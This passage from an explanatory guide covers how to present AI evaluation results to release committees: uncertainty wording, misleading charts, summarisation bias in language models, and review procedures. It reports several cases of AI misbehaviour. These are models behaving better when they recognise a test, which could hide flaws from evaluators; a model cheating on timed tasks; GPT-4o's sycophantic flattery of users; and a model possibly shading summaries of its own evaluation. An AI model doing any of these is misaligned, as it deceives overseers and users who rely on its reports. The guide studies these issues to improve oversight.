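A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 showed elevated awareness of being evaluated, but thinks this is unlikely to have significantly undermined the alignment assessment. METR warns that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

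### Can reviewers act on an uncertain result?

A committee given three estimates and several caveats might approve nothing, or ignore the caveats and go with its first impression. But reviewers don't always need a precise estimate, because they only need to know whether the plausible values fall on the same side of their limit. No failures in 50 trials is good enough if the limit is a 10% failure rate, but if the limit is 1%, the committee needs about 250 more trials without a failure. For METR's result, it could ask whether it would make the same decision at 11 hours as at 270.

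Hofman's experiments also offer some reassurance. People who saw the wide prediction intervals still named a price, and their price was closer to the sensible one. However, they had to answer to continue, whereas a committee can postpone its decision.

Writers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust in them. Neither Hofman's experiments nor Budescu's 2009 study measured this. McDowell and Kause, in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, point out that researchers have not tested many of the available formats for their effect on trust. Kim and Song found that people accepted an AI's suggestions more readily when they saw no performance figure, which suggests that disclosure can reduce trust. But some loss of trust is appropriate when a result is weak, so it is more useful to ask whether readers trust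 strong results more than weak ones.

### Putting the uncertainty into words

The experiments on the climate panel's wording support printing the range beside the word each time, because a table of definitions elsewhere did little. Budescu and colleagues also advise writers to narrow the range when the evidence allows it. Readers in their study responded to narrower ranges by giving narrower estimates. For a rating based on judgement, a developer could write:

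> We judge the risk that this model causes a serious security breach in its first year of use to be very low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000). This range comes from the estimates of eight staff members, not from a measured rate. It assumes that our monitoring would catch most attempts.

For measured results, writers can put the range first. METR did this in an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, giving a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. The benefit may be modest. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) found that adding averages to charts of uncertainty biased estimates and decisions only slightly, though the study did not test sentences.

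The writer should also name the kind of interval and put the assumption that moves the result most right beside the number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that assumption is the treatment of cheating:

> We could not measure this model's time horizon reliably. The estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), 71 hours if we discard attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400) and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The intervals do not account for uncertainty about which scoring rule is right.

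For the clean record, one more sentence is enough: "The model did not fail in 50 independent trials, so its failure rate could be as high as 6% (one-sided 95% upper bound), or higher if our grader missed failures." The words "one-sided" matter because the usual two-sided 95% interval for the same result extends to about 7%.

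## Choosing between text, tables and charts

The same numbers can look more or less important depending on whether they are in a sentence, a table or a chart, and some of these forms are much easier to misread than others.

### One difference drawn three ways

Suppose an old model answers 91 of 100 test questions correctly and a new one answers 93. A writer could draw this result in at least three ways:

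| Bar chart | Old model's bar | New model's bar | How the bars compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, axis from 90 to 94 | 25% of the chart's height | 75% | New bar is three times as tall |
| Correct answers, axis from 0 to 100 | 91% | 93% | New bar is about 2% taller |
| Errors, axis from 0 to 10 | 90% | 70% | New bar is about 22% shorter |

The charts are equivalent summaries, since a careful reader could work out all the numbers from any of them. But a bar's height represents its value, and starting the axis at 90 cuts off most of that height. The new model's score is 2.2% higher than the old one's, but its bar in the first chart is 200% taller, which magnifies the relative difference about 91 times.

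The axis from 0 to 100 isn't necessarily the fairest choice. A hospital that has to deal with every mistake may care most that the new model makes 22% fewer of them, and that reduction is barely visible on the chart.

None of the three charts shows that the difference could be due to chance. With only 100 questions, the 95% intervals run from about 84% to 95% for the old model and from 86% to 97% for the new one. Error bars that long wouldn't fit on an axis from 90 to 94, which is a good sign that the axis is too narrow.

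### Shortened axes and warnings

In *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019), Correll, Bertini and Franconeri found that the same difference seemed more important when the y-axis covered a narrower range. This happened with both bar and line charts, so switching from bars to lines doesn't solve the problem.

Correll and colleagues marked some of their charts to show that the axis was broken or that the bars continued past the edge, but these marks did not substantially reduce the exaggeration. The researchers conclude that people judge the size of an effect by eye rather than calculating it from the labels.

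Quantitative training offers little protection against misleading charts. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that bar graphs whose vertical axis started above zero misled PhD students in both the humanities and quantitative fields. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant when no one had warned them about the axis. A committee of engineers may therefore be misled by such charts too.

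Correcting people after they have seen a misleading graph may work better. Science communication researcher Winnifred Wijnker studied whether people can recover from such a graph, and Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022) reports that they don't necessarily stay misled. This can be consistent with the other findings, because a person may accept a later correction and still misjudge a chart that has only a small mark on its axis.

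Correll and colleagues also reject a strict division into honest and dishonest charts, because there is no general rule for how important a difference should look. For example, a fever of 39°C would be hard to tell from a normal temperature of 37°C on a chart that started at 0°C. The designer has to decide how much a difference matters and choose the axis to match. In an AI evaluation, the writer could make both decisions in advance, when choosing the comparators.

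### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

When OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025, some bars in its charts did not match the numbers printed on them. One chart showed "coding deception" rates of 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for its predecessor o3, but o3's bar was much taller, according to Analytics Insight. Another chart, with scores of 74.9 for GPT-5, 69.1 for o3 and 30.8 for GPT-4o, made o3 and GPT-4o look closer than they were.

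OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the faulty charts from the GPT-5 launch a "mega chart screwup", as Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports. He blamed tired staff who had been working late, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals remain in the livestream recording.

Viewers could tell from the printed numbers that something was wrong, but not what it was. The corrected post gives GPT-5's deception rate as 16.5%. If o3's 47.4% was right, GPT-5 deceived about a third as often as o3, so the bars gave a more accurate impression than the printed numbers, and a careful viewer who trusted the numbers would have reached the wrong conclusion.

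The chart also caused confusion about whether higher or lower was better. Analytics Insight described GPT-5's 50% deception rate as "slightly better" than o3's 47.4%, although a higher rate is worse. A "lower is better" note might have prevented this mistake. Someone who did not draw the charts could catch the other mistakes by checking the bars and printed numbers against the original results.

### Accuracy and fairness in words and bars

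Reviewers often have to weigh one property of a model against another. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the way results are displayed affects how people make this trade-off. Participants chose between pairs of investment models after seeing each model's past returns for men and women. One model was fair, with equal returns for both groups, and the other was biased but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. The researchers told participants that more accurate models earned higher returns.

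In the first experiment, 1,326 people made 48 choices each, with the returns either written out or drawn as bars. People who read text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts. Both versions gave the same four returns per choice, so anyone who could read the bars accurately had the same information, and the format itself seems to have steered people's choices. Even a cautious calculation that counts each person only once puts the 95% interval for the 15-point gap at about 9 to 21 points.

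Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to subtract one group's return from the other's, while bars draw attention to the largest value. Consistent with this, participants who saw bars were more likely to say they had picked the model that paid their own gender best.

The advantage of text disappeared in the second experiment. Its 410 participants saw either text, in eight wordings, or bars, in four designs. They chose the fair model 40.95% of the time with text and 42.71% with bars. Changing the wording of the text or the colours or direction of the bars made little difference.

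Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the first covered many levels of bias and the second covered only two. This difference may explain the different results, but it also means that text doesn't make people favour fairness at every level of bias. The paper's abstract mentions only the advantage of text.

The p-value reported for the small reversal (p < .001) is misleading because the test treated thousands of computer-generated resamples as separate observations. Simply running more resamples could have lowered it. With only about 205 people per form, a gap of less than two points could easily be chance.

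In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some of which carried the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender".

| Where the warning appeared | Share choosing the fair model |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

The correct warning raised the share by 16 points. It mostly repeated what the bars showed, so the versions with and without it were nearly equivalent, although the warning also suggested that someone considered the gap serious. The false warning contradicted the data, so its effect counts as a response to misinformation rather than steering. Still, many people avoided the fair model even though they could see that it paid both groups the same.

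Gaba and colleagues conclude that telling people a model is biased affects them more than showing them its biased record, so they advise designers to use such warnings with caution. The same may apply to a heading such as "Passes fairness checks" above a chart of error rates, since a reviewer could accept the heading without examining the chart. But each participant in the study saw charts with and without the warning, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to act on it.

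The stakes were also low, because participants received the same pay whichever models they picked. When they invested for a client instead of themselves, the share choosing the fair model rose from 33.4% to 38.4% among men and from 47.3% to 50.0% among women. Reviewers usually decide on behalf of others, so they may give fairness slightly more weight than people investing for themselves. The experiments can't show which display leads to better decisions, because people can reasonably disagree about how much average return to give up for equal treatment.

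### Making a table of errors readable

Here is the confusion matrix for the medical model described earlier:

| | Model raised an alarm | Model cleared the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient was ill | 90 | 10 |
| Patient was healthy | 495 | 9,405 |

Specialists would label these cells "true positive", "false negative", "false positive" and "true negative". Shen, Jin and colleagues surveyed 102 people for *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020) and found that 98% had trouble with such terms.

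Shen and colleagues then gave 483 people the results of an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each person saw one of five displays, answered 11 questions about it, and rated how easy it was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix with standard terms | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
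| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" added about 1.5 correct answers (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 2.2). The flow chart added another 0.73, but that gain would not remain significant after a simple correction for comparing three new designs with the matrix, and the flow chart was not clearly better than the bar chart. People also didn't find the flow chart easier to understand, so the display reviewers say they prefer may not be the one they read most accurately.

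All five displays contained the same counts, but the study tested understanding and did not ask anyone to approve or reject the algorithm, so it can't show whether the choice of display affects that decision. It does show that it is hard to be a "careful reader", since people using the standard matrix got about four in ten questions wrong.

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports the same concern about model cards from one of the 30 people interviewed, a policy researcher who warned that terms such as "precision" and "recall" would confuse lay readers.

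Readers who don't understand a summary may not object to it. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, asked 349 people about rules for fair hiring and found that those who understood a rule less well tended to be less negative about it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a committee shouldn't take a lack of questions as proof that everyone understood a table.

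### Displays that add facts

Some studies of presentation change the information as well as its form. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked people which facts about a person an algorithm should use to predict reoffending or failure to repay a loan. They analysed answers from 75 participants, who saw either a written summary of each group or a scatterplot of individual cases.

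Overall, people were more willing to include a fact after reading text, but the effect depended on the fact. In the loan scenario, the published model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including facts directly related to lending, such as the loan amount, and cut the odds of including demographic facts, such as age, by more than half.

Readers couldn't reconstruct individual cases from the group summaries, and they would struggle to work out the summaries from thousands of dots. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a display's form from the effect of the information it gave. Its participants were also choosing inputs for an algorithm, which is an earlier decision than whether to approve a finished system.

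Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, added facts on purpose. They gave 85 people the kind of information that a developer might have before releasing a cancer-detection system. In one example, a model trained only on patients from Race A was 88% accurate, while one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

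- 88% accuracy for both groups
- 83% accuracy for both groups
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separately trained models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both groups. When one model was 10 points more accurate, they gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap, even though the system with 88% accuracy for both groups would serve Race A just as well and Race B better. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the original accuracies.

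The amount of training data also mattered. Participants did not clearly favour preserving the accuracy gap when the group with the more accurate model also had more data. They favoured it more clearly when that group had less data, perhaps because a lack of data could no longer explain the other group's poor results.

The added facts were relevant, so this isn't steering. The study does show how much a summary might change a verdict by leaving out the reason for a gap. But its results come from a narrow group, because the researchers recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning, and only 85 of the 380 who began the survey met the criteria for inclusion.

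### Matching the form to the decision

Each display makes some comparisons easy and leaves others to the reader, so none is neutral for every decision. A flow chart of the medical model could start with the patients and split the 100 who are ill into 90 the model found and 10 it missed. A hospital needs this chart to decide whether the model misses too many patients. The chart could instead start with the model's 585 alarms and split them into 90 correct and 495 false, which is what a doctor needs to decide how to respond to an alarm. The model looks much better in the first chart, although both are drawn from the same results.

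A writer can start with the question the reviewer has to answer. If a committee needs to know whether a score is above a limit, one sentence with the score, its interval and the limit may be enough. A table works better for looking up exact error rates for several groups. If the size of the gap between two groups matters, the writer should print the gap, since a reader may not do the subtraction. A chart is more useful for showing a pattern across many results, such as accuracy falling as documents get longer.

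Bars that reviewers need to compare should start from the same line. Long and Kay (2024) describe experiments by Cleveland and McGill in which people estimated the ratio between two bars more accurately when the bars shared a baseline. If the differences are too small to see on a full axis, the writer could plot the errors instead or put the numbers in a table.

When a summary will inform several decisions, the writer can put a table of the underlying numbers beside the chart so reviewers can make comparisons the chart doesn't show. Neither Gaba nor Shen tested whether such a table weakens the chart's influence.

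## Using a language model to write the summary

A writer with a 200-page evaluation report and a deadline can ask a language model to condense it. The draft will probably read well, so changes in meaning are easy to miss. Suppose the report on the malware test contains this passage:

> With safety filters on, the model refused 970 of 1,000 requests for malicious software. It complied with 25 of the 50 requests in Swahili. We did not test conversations of more than one message.

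A language model might condense it to:

> The model reliably refuses requests for malicious software and is suitable for release with its current safety filters.

The draft turns a count from one test into a claim about what the model does in general. It omits the Swahili result and the gap in the testing, and it adds a recommendation the testers never made. Because the draft contains no numbers, checking its figures would not reveal these errors.

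### Broader claims than the source supports

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion "generalised" if it did at least one of three things:

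- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a finding in the present tense
- recommended an action

For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This description left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

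Overall, the models' summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the abstracts did. Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than their sources, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. The table shows results for four of the newer models on the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
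|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Most models produced generalised conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Across the whole study, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when asked, but the difference was only seven summaries in 100 and could be due to chance. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler possibility is that the instruction produced longer summaries, which have more room for a sentence that counts as generalised.

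Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, looked more promising. Summaries written at temperature 0 had 76% lower odds of containing a generalised conclusion than those written at 0.7. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature, so a writer may need a developer's interface.

People generalised less than the models when summarising full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical specialists summarise research for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the original articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the specialists' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, this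 ratio would imply that about 83% of the models' summaries did. The specialists are a demanding comparison, because human writers can add spin, and press officers and marketing staff may exaggerate more than specialists do.

These figures are based only on wording, and some of the changes are harmless. "The model refuses 97% of these requests" would count as generalised because of its tense, though it would mislead few reviewers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

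Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the percentages are out of date. But a newer model isn't necessarily a safer choice, because most of the models tested in March 2025 generalised more than the older ones.

### Changes in tone and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. On average across the models, the summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases.

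An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four models, 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and reported an average of 21.86%. The average rose when Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B at a peer reviewer's request. These newer models changed the label of more than 40% of the interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four.

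Most of the changes categorized in the earlier version were small. Depending on the model, 1.6% to 4.0% of the product-review summaries switched from positive to negative or the reverse, as did at most 0.8% of the interview summaries. The most common change for product reviews was from positive to neutral, so these models were not simply making everything sound better.

A summary can get a different label from the original text without distorting it. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, then complains about its storage and battery and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. But the summary mentions some of the praise as well as the return, and many readers would call it fair. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected more generally that many texts mix praise and criticism, but the method allows only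 one label for each.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. They split each source into thirds and used software to score how similar the summary was to each part. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was more similar to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. The editor handling the paper's peer review questioned the assumption that every part of an interview deserves equal weight, since a summary has to select. If an evaluation report puts its headline scores first and its limitations on page 140, a model that favours early passages will tend to drop the limitations.

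Repetition, as well as position, may affect what a summary emphasizes. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in a working paper that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake reviews, because fake reviews resemble one another and the software picks out common themes. By analogy, if a report ends each of its ten chapters with "the risk remains low", a model might emphasize that sentence over a warning that appears once.

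In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied news summaries by 27 models and found that these summaries often framed events more than human-written ones did. Framing rates were higher for science and public health, the topics closest to an evaluation report.

Instructions and technical fixes did little to prevent changes in tone. Alessa and colleagues evaluated 18 remedies, and none worked in every case. When they told Llama-3-8B to be mindful of omissions and changes in sentiment, the share of product reviews with a changed tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share of summaries favouring the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. The best remedy for tone with that model lowered the share of reviews with a changed tone only from 14.5% to 13.6%. It did so by making negative words less likely, which would be dangerous in a safety summary that needs words such as "failed" and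 "unsafe".

### What shoppers decided

Two experiments, both using product reviews, measured readers' intentions as well as the text. In Alessa and colleagues' experiment, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university and the paper's abstract describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

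The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would probably have much less effect. If 3% of summaries were that distorted and the rest had no effect, the average purchase rate would rise by about one percentage point. The experiment also doesn't isolate steering, because a summary that turns a bad review into a good one no longer reports the same facts.

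In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 278 people. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read Amazon's description, then either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, then the other. After each stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it.

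The AI summaries moved people's ratings and intentions in the expected direction, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The order in which people read them mattered most. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had similar influence in either position. Because everyone eventually saw both sources, this order effect is closer to steering than anything in the smaller study.

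Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. They seem to have been poor judges of what had influenced them, like the estate agents who denied relying on the asking price.

Wang and colleagues created the negative summaries by rewriting real ones, for example by changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow". This let them control the tone, but it meant the experiment did not measure the effect of errors that models make on their own. No group read a summary written by a person, so the experiment also can't show whether AI authorship made a difference.

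### From shoppers to expert reviewers

These effects would probably differ in size for a committee reviewing an AI system. The shoppers risked nothing, and most had no special knowledge of the products. In the trials of spin described earlier, clinicians' ratings shifted less than those of patients and caregivers, so experts may also be less swayed by a slanted AI summary than shoppers are.

Other differences could make a committee more vulnerable to a bad summary. Wang's participants could read all the customer reviews they received in a few minutes, and those reviews could change a first impression formed from the summary. A committee can't read thousands of transcripts, so it may never see the evidence that would correct the summary's errors.

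The closest evidence from experts is about AI feedback rather than summaries. At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, an AI tool suggested improvements to reviews that researchers had already submitted. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed some of these researchers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment. However, they had formed their opinions before the tool commented, whereas a committee usually reads the summary before forming one.

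### When a model summarises its own results

A developer may use a model to summarise an evaluation of that same model or of its successor. The developer benefits from a favourable summary, and a language model makes one easier to produce, because staff can generate ten drafts in a few minutes and keep the one they like best, perhaps believing it is the clearest.

The model could add its own bias. If training has taught it to describe its developer's products favourably, it may do the same in a safety summary. An evaluation for deception raises a more basic problem, because the committee would be relying on the model's honesty to learn whether the model is honest. A model that fails to recognise working malware when it grades the test is also likely to miss it when it writes the summary.

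These are reasons for caution, but the experiments above did not measure any of them. A developer could test for favouritism by giving the model the same report under its own name and under a rival's, then comparing the drafts over many runs. Having an older model summarise its successor's results avoids self-description, but the two models have the same developer and may share the same blind spots. A competitor's model avoids some of these problems, but the developer would have to send it confidential results.

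### Checking the draft

Four checks would catch most of the problems in the malware draft.

| Step | What it would catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Link every claim to a table or passage in the report | "Suitable for release" has no source | Not tested in these studies |
| List the report's qualifications and mark each as kept or dropped | The Swahili result and the untested longer conversations are missing | Peters and Chin-Yee compared the wording of sources and summaries on a large scale, but did not test whether corrections help readers |
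| Have someone write a second summary without seeing the first | A second writer might lead with the Swahili failures | Not tested in these studies |
| Have a person check every number and every "no" | A missing total, or "no failures in 50 trials" shortened to "no failures" | Not tested in these studies |

The second summary should come from a person or from another developer's model, because the same model may well repeat its mistakes. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave some models the same texts again, the overall rate of generalised conclusions did not change significantly.

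The person checking numbers should pay special attention to any that aren't in the report, such as an earlier model's score. Alessa and colleagues found that models gave false answers to about 60% of questions about news from after their training data ended. A model could likewise give false results for recent AI systems if it fills them in from memory.

A second model can list possible mismatches, but a person should decide whether each one matters. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores for research papers by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 by changing the papers' presentation but not their methods or results. A model that checks a summary could be swayed in the same way.

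### Disclosing the model's part

Readers usually can't tell from a system card's prose whether a model drafted it, so they depend on the developer to disclose it. Writers may not think light editing needs to be disclosed. On a form submitted with their paper, Alessa and colleagues reported using ChatGPT and Grammarly to improve its grammar, formatting and clarity. They left this out of the main paper because it had not influenced the findings. That may well be true, but their research shows that a model can change a text's tone without changing its subject.

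A useful disclosure names the model, the parts it worked on and the checks that people made:

> Model A drafted this summary from chapters 3 to 7 of the evaluation report, which covers Model A's successor. Two members of the evaluation team checked every number and every negative statement against the results tables. They restored three qualifications that the draft had dropped.

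## Organising the review so that the summary does not decide it

Even an accurate summary can have too much influence if a committee reads nothing else before it votes. An organisation can limit that influence by controlling who sees which evidence and in what order.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

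The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also compared the update with the old version in an A/B test, and the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had spent time with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it. The company went with the users' positive response and started the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

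OpenAI now says launching was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake seemed to be trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' judgement.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also lists among its A/B measures. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to score well on those ratings even if its answers aren't good for people. The testers' doubts did not depend on the ratings.

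OpenAI's account shows that the company gave measurements more weight than impressions, but not whether wording played a part. OpenAI doesn't say what document the decision-makers read or how it described the testers' concerns. A summary that said "some testers felt the model was slightly off" would have been easier to dismiss than one that said "two of our five testers would not release this". The account also covers only one decision, in hindsight, and doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

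OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good. A committee still has to decide how to weigh the two.

### A review in six steps

| Step | Error it should prevent | Evidence that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the question and the decision rule before the results arrive | Setting a limit that the result happens to meet | Good reasons from clinical trials, but no test on release decisions |
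| Read a sample of raw results and record a private judgement | Seeing the raw results through the summary's conclusions | Strong for the first judgement, weak for the final one |
| Read the summary | Relying too much on a small sample | Arithmetic, and trials of summary tables in medicine |
| Write down the best case against one's own view | Looking only for support | Experiments on opinions and anchoring |
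| Discuss the differences | Repeating what everyone already knows | Experiments on group decisions |
| Record the decision, the reasons and any dissent | Careless decisions and forgotten warnings | Mixed |

For the malware test, the committee could write: "Should we release the model with its current filters? We will hold it if the compliance rate could plausibly be above 5%, or if it exceeds 10% in any language." The model complied with 30 of 1,000 requests (95% interval about 2% to 4.3%), which is within the first limit, but it complied with half of the requests in Swahili, so the committee would hold it. A committee that wrote its rule after reading about the 3% average might not have thought to ask about languages.

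### Judging before reading the summary

Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. They do this because examiners can be inconsistent when they know too much. In a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues, five experts each re-examined a pair of prints that they had once judged to match, after hearing that the pair was a notorious false match. Four of them changed their conclusion. The study was small and did not test linear sequential unmasking itself.

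Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested the order of judgement and advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave advice that was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the advice, and the other half saw the advice first.

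| Third defendant, with wrong advice | Own judgement first | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when giving their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

The first row shows a large benefit from judging early. But much of it disappeared once these participants saw the wrong advice, and the remaining gap of nine points was not significant (p = .256). The rough 95% interval was −7 to 25 points, so a useful benefit is still possible. Of the 74 participants who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium".

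Judging first also had a drawback when the advice was right. Only 35% of the people who judged without the advice were correct about both of the first two defendants, compared with 63% of those who had already seen it.

In a second experiment with 260 people, Agudo and colleagues used clearer cases and asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's advice gave an average of 18, and those who had seen it gave an average of 28.

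The form may explain why the early judgements didn't last. At the final step, participants were asked to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, not their own. A review form could instead start from the reviewer's first judgement and ask what in the summary justifies changing it. None of these experiments tested that version.

Reviewers also need enough raw material to form a judgement. In the malware example, someone who reads 30 random transcripts has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. If six reviewers each read a different 30, they have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one between them, and will find about five on average. Reviewers should therefore get different samples and pool what they notice.

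A recorded first judgement also lets an organisation measure how far the summary moved each reviewer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes the "weight of advice". This is usually the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the advice. Suppose a reviewer guesses from the transcripts that the model complies with 10% of requests, reads 3% in the summary and settles on 5%. The weight is (10 − 5) / (10 − 3), or about 0.71.

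The summary covers 1,000 transcripts and the reviewer has read 30, so a large change in the reviewer's judgement is sensible if the summary is accurate. A high weight on the summary is therefore not evidence of steering. But if reviewers who read one of two equivalent summaries change their judgements much more than those who read the other, the wording is a likely cause.

### Reading, arguing and discussing

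Medicine offers a model for the summary that reviewers read at the third step. Many systematic reviews include a "summary of findings" table, which lists each important outcome, the size of the effect, the number of patients and how certain the evidence is. In two small randomised trials published in 2010, Sarah Rosenbaum and colleagues found that such tables helped readers find and understand the main results. The trials measured comprehension, not treatment decisions. A table for an AI release could list the testers' concerns in their own row, with a rating of certainty, alongside the benchmark scores.

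Before the discussion, each reviewer writes down the strongest reason their own view might be wrong. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this idea on people with strong views on the death penalty. Participants became less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not when asked to be fair. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues later found that car experts relied less on a suggested price after listing reasons it might be wrong.

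General warnings seem less reliable than specific questions. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. The first gave people a success or failure rate. The other two used a general statement that AI systems make mistakes, and this clearly reduced errors during AI-assisted work in only one of those two.

The discussion should start with the private judgements, because groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by giving each member of a group only some of the facts about several candidates. The groups often missed the best candidate, whose strengths were visible only when members combined what they knew. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups did better on such tasks when their members disagreed at the start, even if none of them favoured the right answer. Reading the private judgements aloud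 would reveal such disagreement before a senior member gives an opinion that others may be reluctant to contradict.

### Making reviewers answer for the decision

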